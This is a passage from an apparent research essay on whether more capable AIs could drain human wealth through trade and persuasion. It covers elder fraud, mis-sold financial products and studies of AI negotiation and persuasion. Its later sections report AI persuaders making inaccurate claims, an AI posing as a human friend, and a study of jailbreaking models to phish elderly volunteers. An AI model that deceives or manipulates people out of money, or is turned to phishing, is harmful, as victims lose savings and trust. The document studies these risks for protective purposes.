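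In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (2020), Lauren Nicholas and colleagues linked the Medicare records of more than 80,000 people who lived alone to their credit reports. People who later received a dementia diagnosis were already more likely to miss payments up to six years beforehand. The difference was less than half a percentage point at first, about what one would expect if only some of the group had begun to decline, and it grew as the diagnosis approached. A missed payment, though rarely a sign of fraud, shows that the owner has lost track of her bills, and for years neither she nor her doctor may know why.

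A third study tested behaviour directly. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Lei Yu and colleagues posed as an invented government agency and contacted 644 people, whose average age was about 85, by letter, email and phone. About two-thirds did not respond, 15 per cent engaged but expressed doubts, and 16 per cent engaged without any apparent scepticism. Those who engaged but expressed doubts had the highest scores of the three groups for cognition and financial literacy. People with higher scores may be more willing to engage because they trust themselves to spot a fraud, which works as long as they are right about their own ability.

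Older people often misjudge their own ability to manage money. In *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy* (2017), Michael Finke, John Howe and Sandra Huston found that scores on a test of financial knowledge fell by about one percentage point a year after age 60, while people's confidence in their ability to manage money did not fall. Fabrizio Mazzonna and Franco Peracchi linked such misjudgment to lost wealth in *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?*, using a large American survey that interviews the same people every two years. People whose memory had declined severely without their noticing were more likely to lose wealth than those who knew of their decline. The losses were mainly in financial assets and fell mostly on richer people who had been active in the stock market.

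That last comparison is the most useful for the debate about AI, because both groups had lost ability but only one had lost much money. This is a correlation, and people who notice their decline may differ in other ways, such as having a spouse who tells them. But one plausible explanation is that people who know they are declining trade less, simplify their affairs or hand them to somebody else.

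### Protection by outsiders

American brokers must ask their customers for the name of a trusted contact, someone the firm may call if it suspects exploitation. The contact has no power to move money. The same industry rules let a firm temporarily hold a payment or trade if it reasonably suspects exploitation of a customer aged 65 or over, or of a younger adult with an impairment. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days, and extensions can bring the total to 55. UA.News' *Americans aged 60+ report losing $3 billion to fraud*, citing CNBC, reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2026, by 414 votes to 2, that would let certain other financial institutions delay transactions when they reasonably suspect exploitation.

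Alongside the holds, banks must file the suspicious activity reports that FinCEN counts, and many states require bank staff to tell adult protective services, the local agencies that investigate the abuse of vulnerable adults. A 2018 federal law protects trained staff from lawsuits over such reports. A report alone does not stop a payment, though, and the money may have passed through several accounts by the time an investigator reads it. Consumers reported fraud losses of $12.8 billion in 2024, and the FTC returned more than $311 million to consumers of all ages in fiscal year 2025.

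Earlier intervention seems to save much more. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the FBI contacted 10,143 people whom it had identified as victims of investment scams, and 77 per cent of them did not know they were being scammed until the call. By the FBI's estimate this prevented $646 million in further losses, or about $64,000 per person. The estimate depends on a guess about what the victims would otherwise have sent, but even if it is several times too high, a call from a stranger who recognised the fraud saved thousands of dollars on average.

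These protections can fail when the outsider is dishonest or the victim won't listen. If a victim's son is the thief, he may also be the trusted contact. A court-appointed guardian has the authority to make transfers that a hold would otherwise catch. Fraudsters prepare victims for the bank's questions. FTC staff who phone people in the middle of a scam have trouble convincing them that the call is from the FTC, because the scammer also claimed to be from the FTC.

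Family members still catch a good deal of this fraud. Someone other than the victim filed about 16 per cent of the 2024 FTC reports of fraud against people aged 80 and over, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for most younger adults. The median loss in the reports filed by others was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole. Relatives may notice only the large losses, or the people who need a relative to report for them may lose the most.

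### How far the comparison reaches

Elder financial abuse is good evidence about what happens when owners depend on managers whom nobody supervises. The taxi driver succeeded because he had a court order and nobody was checking, not because he outwitted his ward. If AIs come to manage human property, they will have the same kind of access, and a disloyal one would not need superhuman skill to abuse it. Elder abuse is weaker evidence that a gap in ability is enough by itself to cause such losses. On AARP's figures, strangers, who have to rely on deception, take only about a quarter of the money.

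Who ends up with the money also matters. When a son drains his mother's account, the wealth stays in the family, and he might have inherited it anyway. Such transfers can ruin the mother while leaving the distribution of wealth between groups almost unchanged. If an AI took the same sum for itself, human wealth would shrink by the full amount.

The unawareness that comes with dementia carries over only in part to healthy people dealing with AI. Dementia impairs the ability to notice one's own decline, but a healthy person has lost nothing and can see that an AI is better at chess, contract law or bond pricing. She can plan around that, as someone with an early diagnosis can sign a power of attorney while she is still able to choose a good attorney. If Mazzonna and Peracchi's result reflects cause and effect, knowing that one is outmatched protects wealth even after the ability is gone. But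 the healthy person cannot tell which particular deal is bad. She may also overrate herself, as Finke and his colleagues' subjects did, because people rarely get clear feedback on a bad investment.

Cognitive decline also leaves traces that a gap in ability would not. When an older woman starts missing payments or wiring money abroad, her bank can see that her behaviour has changed. A person dealing with a much more capable AI would go on behaving as she always had. Her trades would look normal, her reasons would sound sensible, and most of her neighbours might be making the same mistake, so a bank that looks for unusual customers would find no transaction to hold.

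The bigger difference is that people dealing with advanced AIs might have no human outsider able to protect them. Nearly every protection for older people hands the decision, at least for a few days, to someone whose judgement is intact, such as a daughter, a compliance officer or an FBI agent. These people do not need to be brilliant, because most of the frauds are obvious to outsiders. If AIs were far better than all humans at valuing assets or influencing people, no daughter or compliance officer could be relied on to judge the deal, and a 15-day delay might not help. Protection would have to come from another AI, or from a rule that works without anyone judging the deal, such as a fixed limit on how much an owner can transfer in a year. Such limits would stop many bad transfers, even when nobody had noticed a fraud, but they would also stop some good ones.

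## How do sellers profit from buyers who cannot judge a product?

A daughter or a bank clerk can often spot a telephone fraud in seconds. A bad financial product is harder to spot because the seller has a licence, the contract is genuine and the printed terms are accurate. Mis-selling means selling someone an unsuitable product by misleading them or exploiting their failure to understand it. Sellers can also profit without mis-selling, by overcharging for a product that suits the buyer well enough. Most of the buyers are healthy adults, so they resemble a person dealing with a more capable AI more closely than people with dementia do.

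### How a formula hides a price

A structured note is a bond whose payout follows a formula, usually tied to share prices. Suppose a buyer pays $1,000 for a one-year note with 8 per cent interest. There is a 15 per cent chance that a certain share will end the year below a set level, in which case she loses 40 per cent of her principal. An ordinary deposit pays 4 per cent.

She has an 85 per cent chance of getting $1,080 and a 15 per cent chance of getting $680, the remaining $600 of principal plus the coupon. The average is

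0.85 × $1,080 + 0.15 × $680 = $1,020

The deposit would give her $1,040 with no risk. She is paying about $20 for the note, and the contract does not state that price.

The brochure leads with the 8 per cent, which she can easily compare with the 4 per cent on her deposit. She also needs to know the chance of the loss, which the contract does not give. On average, the note does at least as well as the deposit only if that chance is 10 per cent or less. A buyer who guesses 5 per cent expects to receive $1,060 and thinks she has found a bargain. To do better than guess, she would need to know how much the share's price tends to move in a year and, if the formula depends on the worst performer among three shares, how likely they are to fall together. She cannot shop around either, because the next bank's note follows a different formula.

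She learns little from owning the note, because most buyers get their $1,080. If the years are independent, someone who buys a similar note every year for five years has a 44 per cent chance of never losing money.

The bank can make money without betting against her. It can invest her $1,000 at 4 per cent, which gives it $1,040 after a year. Her promise to absorb a $400 loss is a kind of insurance, which the bank can sell to options traders. The promise costs her $60 on average, but traders usually pay more than the average cost for protection against a crash. If they pay $65, the bank keeps $25 after paying the coupon and meeting its other obligations, whatever happens to the share price.

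In the share formula, a shortfall of 2 per cent a year cuts a group's share of all wealth from 90 to 55 per cent in a century. For that to happen, owners would have to keep all their wealth in such notes while the other side earned the deposit rate, and hardly anyone does that today.

### What the notes were worth

Henderson and Pearson (2011), in *The dark side of financial innovation*, used option-pricing methods to value 64 issues of SPARQS, a Morgan Stanley note tied to the share price of a single company. On average, buyers paid almost 8 per cent more than the notes were worth. Under reasonable assumptions about the shares, the average expected return was slightly below zero, so a buyer could have expected to do better by holding cash. The notes offered no tax or other advantage that would explain the price. An earlier draft, Henderson and Pearson (2009), suggested that when investors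 overestimate the chance of some event, a bank can profit by selling them a note that pays out if the event happens, because they will overvalue it.

SPARQS were one product in one country, but Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, ran a text analysis of 55,000 payoff formulas from notes sold to European households between 2002 and 2010. Over those years the formulas became more complex, risky products became more common, and the notes' headline rates did not fall when interest rates did. More complex notes had higher headline rates and more risk. An earlier version, Célérier and Vallée (2015), reported that the more complex notes also earned the banks more and performed worse for buyers. Banks favoured complex notes with high headline rates when interest rates were low, which is when savers are most disappointed with their deposits. These are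 correlations. Some buyers may have wanted the extra risk, but that would not explain the banks' higher margins.

Much of what buyers pay in fees goes to whoever recommends the product. Swedroe (2023), summarising research by Petra Vokata on notes that offer high yields to buyers who take on share-price risk, reports that brokers received nearly half of the fees. Vokata conservatively estimates that American households lost more than $1.5 billion on these notes over the period she studied.

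Mark Egan's *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (2019) isolates the broker's part by comparing pairs of nearly identical notes. The same bank would offer two notes tied to the same share at about the same time, with one paying less interest than the other. Customers often bought the worse note, though nobody who saw both should have. Brokers earned a fee about 1.1 percentage points higher, on average, for selling it. Buyers could have avoided the worse note without being able to value an option if they had known the better one existed, but the higher fee gave the brokers they relied on a reason not to tell them.

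Some evidence also favours these products. Calvet, Celerier and colleagues (2017), in *Can Financial Innovation Solve Household Reluctance to Take Risk?*, followed Swedish households and found that structured products made them more likely to invest in the stock market, and to invest more. The effect was strongest among older households and those with lower wealth and lower IQ scores. If these households would otherwise have used a savings account, even an overpriced product could have left them richer, provided the seller's margin left them enough of the stock market's higher return. The margin on SPARQS used up the whole expected return.

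### Does competition protect the naive?

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson argued in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) that margins can survive even fierce competition, although economists might expect a rival bank to offer the same note for less until the margin disappears. They call a price shrouded when the seller hides it and some buyers do not think about it, such as the cost of ink for someone buying a printer.

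Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and every hotel charges $40 for extras such as parking and breakfast, which cost the hotel almost nothing. Half the guests don't think about the extras when they book and end up paying for them. The other half plan ahead and avoid them, which is a $5 inconvenience. Hotels earn an average of $20 per guest from extras, so competition pushes the room price down to $80. Another hotel could charge $100 upfront with everything included.

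| | Hotel with hidden extras | Hotel with one honest price |
|---|---|---|
| What a naive guest expects to pay | $80 | $100 |
| What a naive guest pays | $120 | $100 |
| What a careful guest pays, including inconvenience | $85 | $100 |

Naive guests choose the hotel with hidden extras because $80 looks cheaper. If the honest hotel paid for advertising to warn them, it would still get no customers, because guests who understood the warning would become careful, and careful guests also do best at the hotel with hidden extras, where they spend $85. No hotel therefore has a reason to warn guests. Hiding the extras is the more profitable choice only if at least one in eight guests is naive. With fewer, a hotel would earn more by charging everyone $5 for the extras, the most that careful guests would pay.

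Laibson reached a much more optimistic result with Leeat Yariv in *Safety in Markets* (2007), which showed that Dutch books cannot exist in a wide class of competitive markets. A Dutch book is a series of trades that a person accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave her poorer. For example, if someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, a trader could charge her a penny for each swap until her money ran out. Philosophers have long used such cases to argue that rational people must have consistent preferences. In a competitive market, if one trader charges a penny for a swap, another will charge half a penny, and so on until swaps are free and she can keep trading without losing money.

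The two results differ mainly in what the buyer gets wrong. The woman with the fruit has inconsistent preferences but sees every price correctly, so a cheaper offer attracts her. The naive hotel guest has ordinary preferences but misses part of the price, so a hotel gains nothing by cutting the hidden part. The optimistic result also needs rival traders at every step, so a buyer who signs a five-year contract with one seller loses that protection for five years.

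Structured notes resemble the hotel, since banks compete on the headline rate and buyers cannot see the margin. But Gabaix and Laibson's hotels make no extra profit, because hidden charges pay for cheap rooms. The overcharge of almost 8 per cent on a SPARQS note was on the whole product, so no cheap part made up for it. Egan's evidence suggests that competition did not return the money to buyers because they find it hard to search for better notes, and because banks compete for the brokers who recommend the notes.

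In the hotel example, the careful guests gain from the naive ones. If humans were the naive customers in a market and AIs the careful ones, money would flow from humans to AIs even if the seller were owned by humans, honest about every term and earning only a normal profit. But *Safety in Markets* gives some reason for hope about simple purchases. A person who buys bread, electricity or index fund shares at a public price from competing sellers should be fairly safe, even if the sellers are far more intelligent than she is.

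### Two mass cases

Payment protection insurance (PPI) repays a British borrower's loan if they fall ill or lose their job. Lenders sold as many as 64 million policies, most of them between 1990 and 2010. Many buyers could never have claimed, because they were self-employed or already ill. Others did not know the insurance was optional, or that the lender had added the whole premium to the loan and was charging interest on it. The Competition Commission, then Britain's competition authority, found that insurers paid out about £14 in claims for every £100 of premiums, compared with more than £50 for car insurance.

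PPI was a simple product, and there were plenty of lenders. But borrowers shopped around for the loan and were offered the insurance after they had chosen a lender. The Commission found that lenders used some of the profit from the insurance to offer cheaper loans, much as the hotels do with their rooms. People who bought the insurance were therefore subsidising people who refused it.

The charity Citizens Advice complained formally to the competition authorities in 2005. The banks challenged new complaint-handling rules in court and lost in 2011. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Susan Plevin's lender had made their relationship unfair under consumer credit law by not telling her that nearly 72 per cent of her premium was commission. This test overlaps with unconscionability, the doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair bargains. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA),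 which regulates British finance, set August 2019 as the final deadline for complaints. By the end of that year firms had paid out more than £38 billion, part of which went to companies that handled claims for a fee.

In Hong Kong, banks sold their depositors "minibonds", which, despite their reassuring name, were not ordinary company bonds. Buyers earned around 5 per cent interest for bearing the risk that any one of several well-known companies might default. Their money went into complicated securities arranged by Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank. When Lehman collapsed in September 2008, more than 30,000 people held about HK$14 billion of minibonds, and many had believed they owned something like a deposit.

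In July 2009 sixteen banks agreed with the regulators to buy back the notes from most customers, at 60 per cent of the original value for people under 65 and 70 per cent for older people. The securities behind the notes later proved to be worth more than expected, and by 2011 most of these customers were due to recover between 85 and 96.5 per cent of their principal. Regulators then made banks separate their investment counters from their deposit counters and record sales conversations.

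Unlike most victims of fraud, both groups of buyers got most of their money back. Redress depended on the sellers being licensed, solvent and still in business years later, and on officials who could work out what had gone wrong. Regulators could check PPI by dividing claims by premiums. An AI seller might not leave such a simple statistic, and it might have no assets to pay compensation.

### Protections that work, and how well

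Regulators' oldest tool is disclosure, which requires sellers to state prices, risks and conflicts of interest. John Beshears and colleagues gave investors a short, clear summary of each fund instead of the full legal document. Investors spent less time reading but chose much the same funds. Disclosure can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser whose pay rose with the estimate. Advisers who had to reveal this exaggerated more. The people they advised discounted the advice, but by too little, and did worse than people who had not been told. Even good disclosure protects only buyers who can use the information, so it protects them less as the gap in ability between buyers and sellers widens.

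Other rules put the duty on the seller. Under an American suitability rule, a broker had to recommend something that fitted the customer's age, means and goals. The worse of Egan's two notes would pass, because it suited the customer as well as the better one. Since 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to act in the customer's best interest, which includes weighing costs and reasonable alternatives. Some evidence suggests that stricter standards change what brokers sell. In 2016 the Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made many brokers fiduciaries. Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that sales of the most expensive variable annuities, which are investments wrapped in an insurance contract, fell by about half after the rule was issued. A court struck it down in 2018. Fiduciary duty is stricter for a manager than best-interest rules are for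 a salesperson, but both depend on someone who can recognise bad advice.

Britain's Consumer Duty, which applied to products on sale from July 2023, goes further by requiring firms to seek good outcomes for their customers and to be able to show that the price is fair for what the customer gets. In early 2024, after the FCA raised concerns, firms stopped selling most guaranteed asset protection insurance, which covers the gap between what a driver owes on a written-off car and what the car insurer pays. Insurers had paid out only 6 per cent of premiums in claims, a lower share than for PPI. This time the regulator stepped in without waiting for millions of complaints. The FCA had been asking about fair value in insurance before the Duty existed, so the Duty may be only partly responsible.

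Eligibility tests keep ordinary people out of a market. In the United States, companies can sell unregistered securities to "accredited investors", who qualify mainly by having a net worth of $1 million or an income of $200,000. Congress excluded the value of the main home from net worth in 2010. The thresholds date from 1982, and inflation has since let many more households qualify. SEC staff estimated the share at 1.8 per cent in 1983 and 18.5 per cent in 2022. Wealth shows that a buyer can survive a loss, but it is poor evidence that she can value what she is buying. A test of whether buyers understand the product might exclude every human if the sellers were AIs.

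The evidence is strongest for limits on the product itself. A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on the price of something, usually made with borrowed money. European regulators found that between 74 and 89 per cent of retail accounts lost money on CFDs. In August 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority capped borrowing at 30 times the customer's stake for major currencies and at 2 times for cryptocurrencies. It also prevented customers from losing more than they had in their accounts, banned bonuses for trading, and required each broker to publish the share of its customers who lost money.

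Some of the best data on such caps come from the United States, which limited borrowing by retail currency traders in 2010. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (2019), by Rawley Heimer and Alp Simsek, compares American traders with European ones, whom the limit did not affect. Trading fell by 23 per cent, and the losses of people who had been borrowing heavily fell by about 40 per cent. Like a yearly limit on transfers, such a cap works without anyone judging the particular deal. But regulators must already know which product is harmful, and when Europe introduced its own limits, some brokers encouraged customers to register as professionals, who were exempt.

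### Private assets in American retirement accounts

The United States is now considering whether to relax one of these protections for tens of millions of savers. In a 401(k) plan, an employer chooses a menu of funds and each worker divides their retirement savings among them. InvestmentNews' *DOL's new 401(k) proposal hailed as step towards 'fairer' retirement system* reports that defined contribution plans, the broader group that includes 401(k)s, held $14.2 trillion at the end of 2025. Whoever picks the menu is a fiduciary under ERISA, a 1974 law. The law does not ban private equity (stakes in companies that are not on a stock exchange) or private credit (loans that funds make directly to companies). The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor's Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that employers have mostly been cautious about offering either, partly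 because workers can sue them.

In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Labor to clarify how employers could offer such assets. The department's proposed rule, *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), came out on 31 March 2026 and would require employers to consider six factors thoroughly and objectively: performance, fees, liquidity (how easily savers can withdraw their money), valuation, benchmarks and complexity. If an employer did so, courts should presume that it had acted prudently. Employers that lack the skill to evaluate a complex fund would have to get help from someone who has it.

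The Labor Department sent its final rule to the White House on 5 November, according to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), but had not released the text by mid-November. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and take control in January 2027. Several of their leading members oppose the rule.

Supporters of private equity in 401(k) plans, such as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, argue that workers would benefit from investments that large pension funds already use, and that fear of lawsuits keeps employers from offering them. Trammell's point that much of the growth in new firms now happens before ordinary savers can buy in gives this argument some support. But *401(k) Plan Investments*, a report by the congressional investigators at GAO, found no consensus in the research on whether private equity beats public shares, or even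 on how to measure the comparison. Employers told GAO they needed education on how funds value private companies.

The risk of being unable to withdraw is easier to see. Private Equity Wire's *401ks and the next wave of democratisation* (2026) reports that early in 2026 investors in one Blue Owl private credit fund asked to withdraw 40.7 per cent of its value. The fund paid out 5 per cent, its limit, so investors got about 12 cents of each dollar they requested. The limit was in the contract and prevents a fire sale of the loans, but it is a serious problem for an investor who needs the money.

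Workers don't seem to be demanding these funds. The Daily Upside's *Do Employees Even Want Alts in 401(k)s?* reports that three members of Congress want the Justice Department and the FBI to investigate nearly 12,000 comments supporting the proposal. Some carried the names of people who had died, and others the names of people who said they had never written them. Private equity firms held 33,575 unsold companies at the end of June, so they have an interest in finding new buyers. PitchBook's *How Safe Is the 401(k) Safe Harbor?* (2026) predicts that private assets will gradually enter the plans anyway, because fund managers, record-keepers and advisers all stand to earn from them.

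The sums at stake for each worker may be modest at first. When Empower, a large plan provider, announced its private funds in 2025, fees ran from 1 to 1.6 per cent and private assets could generally make up no more than 10 per cent of a worker's portfolio, according to Money Talks News' *Trump's Labor Department Is Opening Your 401(k) to Private Equity* (2026). At those limits, the fees would take 0.16 per cent of the whole portfolio each year. Officials expect most of the new money to arrive through target-date funds, which adjust their mix of assets as retirement approaches. These funds often hold the savings of workers who never picked a fund, so a worker could come to own private equity without making any decision.

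Workers who think their employer chose retirement investments badly can sue, but the Supreme Court may soon make that harder. Winston Anderson, a former Intel employee, sued in 2019 over hedge funds and private equity in the company's retirement plans. Lower courts dismissed the case because he had not named a comparable investment that did better. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Signals Support for 'Meaningful Benchmark' Requirement* reports that at the hearing on 6 October 2026 the justices seemed inclined to require such a comparison, though the investment need not be identical to the fund in dispute. GAO found no agreement on the right comparison for private equity, so workers might have trouble finding one that a court would accept.

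## How well does AI already persuade and negotiate against people?

The brokers, bankers and fraudsters in the cases so far were all human. Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do some of the same work. Researchers have tested them at haggling, fundraising, fraud and investing. The results bear on whether AIs can turn greater ability into gains at an owner's expense, the second step in the case for loss without seizure. So far the models have done much better in conversation than on the stock market.

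### A week of haggling at Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold its employees' belongings (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered, and each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's chat system, and no human could step in.

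Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not know which until they had answered a survey about all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants then exchanged the goods in person, and one received a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

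Because Haiku was assigned at random, differences in results should come from the models and not from what people owned. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that the price differences may be overstated if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

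The people on the losing side gave little sign of noticing. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If nobody had a preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus. Someone may also reasonably care more about getting the right book than about saving $2.

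Participants' instructions to their agents made little difference. Some asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to bargain hard and open with low offers. Aggressive sellers' items went for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic notes that a study by Imas, Lee and Misra found a larger effect from how people prompt their agents, so the question is open.

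The market was small and friendly. The participants were volunteers who had to meet to hand over the goods, and no company was trying to profit from them. The weaker side might lose more in a harsher market. It might lose less in a market for new goods, where buyers can look up prices, which they can't do for a colleague's broken bicycle.

How much such losses reduce an owner's wealth depends on how often she trades. A rentier who lives on 4 per cent of her wealth a year and overpays by 12 per cent for everything loses about half a per cent of her wealth a year. If she also sold and replaced a fifth of her assets every year on terms as bad as Haiku's, she would lose about 5 per cent a year, as much as in the worst case in the earlier table of human shares.

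### Where the weaker agent loses most

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, ran a larger test without human participants. Nine models bargained with each other over real cars, electronic goods and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers compared prices in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal every time DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, was paired with itself or with any of three weaker models. The weaker models sold for 7 to 14 per cent less than DeepSeek-R1 did. As buyers, they paid only 1 to 2 per cent more.

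Buyers and sellers lost about equally in Anthropic's market. A likely reason for the difference is the retail price. A buyer who can see it can bargain down from there, even with a poor agent, whereas a seller under pressure can drop a long way towards cost. This fits the earlier finding that people are fairly safe when competing sellers post public prices.

Some weaker agents lost money in cruder ways. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of deals and, as a seller, accepted less than the wholesale cost in about 8 per cent. When buyers had budgets above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail, typically after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it. The average discount also shrank by nearly 9 points as the buyer's budget grew, because agents with plenty to spend settled sooner. A rich owner could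 therefore pay more just because her agent knows she can afford to.

Newer tests suggest that knowing more about the other side does not yet give a model much advantage. In the pessimistic argument, AIs work out what an owner wants and use it against her. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents given information about the other side's preferences used it accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better terms. They often gave up more than they got in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) set up a sale in which any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both sides, and varied whether the buyer or the seller was in the stronger position. Models mostly did not adjust to the change in position. One reached the same median price for a strong seller as for a weak one.

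A more capable model may also benefit both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, found that more capable models captured more of the total gain available to buyer and seller, and were better at avoiding contracts that left either side worse off than no deal. When the seller made the first offer, the agents agreed 99 per cent of the time, but they took three rounds where an ideal bargainer would have needed one or two. After accounting for losses from delay, they achieved 66 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 93 per cent for the ideal.

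Most of these tests don't include people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a test that compared groups of humans with groups of language models in bargaining games. Both groups made similar total gains, but the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while the humans asked for more and were refused more often. People can also exploit a model's tendency to please. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office as an experiment called Project Vend. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free goods, and the shop lost money.

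### Persuasion that moves money

Researchers have directly compared AI with skilled humans at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners, run between October 2025 and May 2026. Most of the team work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. In three of the experiments, each listener rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

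The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AIs, leading models from several companies, did better than every human group. The table shows the average change in opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

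| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, debaters were still 4.1 points behind it. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI match the length and speed of the debaters' replies. This also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and listeners were very poor at telling when a persuader was making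 things up.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

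These effects had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the listeners again. AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had almost disappeared. Among people who received a second £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, those who had talked to the AI gave no detectably more of it than those who had talked to a canvasser. If persuasion wears off this quickly, an AI would have to continue talking to an owner to keep influencing her. But the charity kept the money from the first conversation. Similarly, an owner who signed a deed and changed her mind four months later would not get her house back, so for large one-off transfers the immediate effect matters more than the lasting one.

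How well an AI changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to how well it gets them to part with money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made people nearly 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and raised donations by 8 pence in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and packing the conversation with facts worked best on opinions but worst on signatures. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found, using free e-books, that chatbots can also steer purchases.

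All these experiments paid strangers to take part and put little at stake. A person deciding about her life savings would probably think longer and ask her family. Tests with larger sums tend to use imaginary money. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, participants divide a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one while an AI argues for one of them.

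### Romance scams and phishing

Fraudsters already use these models. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in compounds, mainly in Southeast Asia, that run romance and investment scams. Many had been trafficked and forced to work there. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87 per cent found targets and won their trust by text message. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None reported that AI had completely taken over trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than the models. Senior staff also kept the last stage, getting the victim to send money, for themselves.

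To see whether AI could do the trust-building, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 did so for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive".

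The sample was very small and mostly from one university. The human partners were staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters, and the two partners recommended different apps, which could explain some of the gap. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than wiring money to a stranger. The result is better evidence that an AI can pass as an attentive friend for a week than that it can take more money than a professional criminal.

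In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into opening a link, to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The researchers sent no human-written messages for comparison, and clicking a link does not by itself mean losing money. One of the twelve, a retired doctor aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

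The larger danger may be that AI makes fraud cheap, even if AI is no more convincing than a person. If this increased older Americans' fraud losses tenfold, they would lose about 1 per cent of their wealth a year, based on the FTC's highest estimate. For now, though, the money would go to human criminals, not AIs.

### Trading against the market

If language models could forecast prices better than people, they could take wealth from human investors without talking to them, as the better-informed trader does in Blume and Easley's example. Published tests give little sign of this. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gave six agents public share prices and news headlines. Some beat a fund that tracks the American stock market, but none earned a significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market as a whole does not explain. The agents bought the companies with the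 best news, but good news did not predict returns, and the agents earned as much without the headlines.

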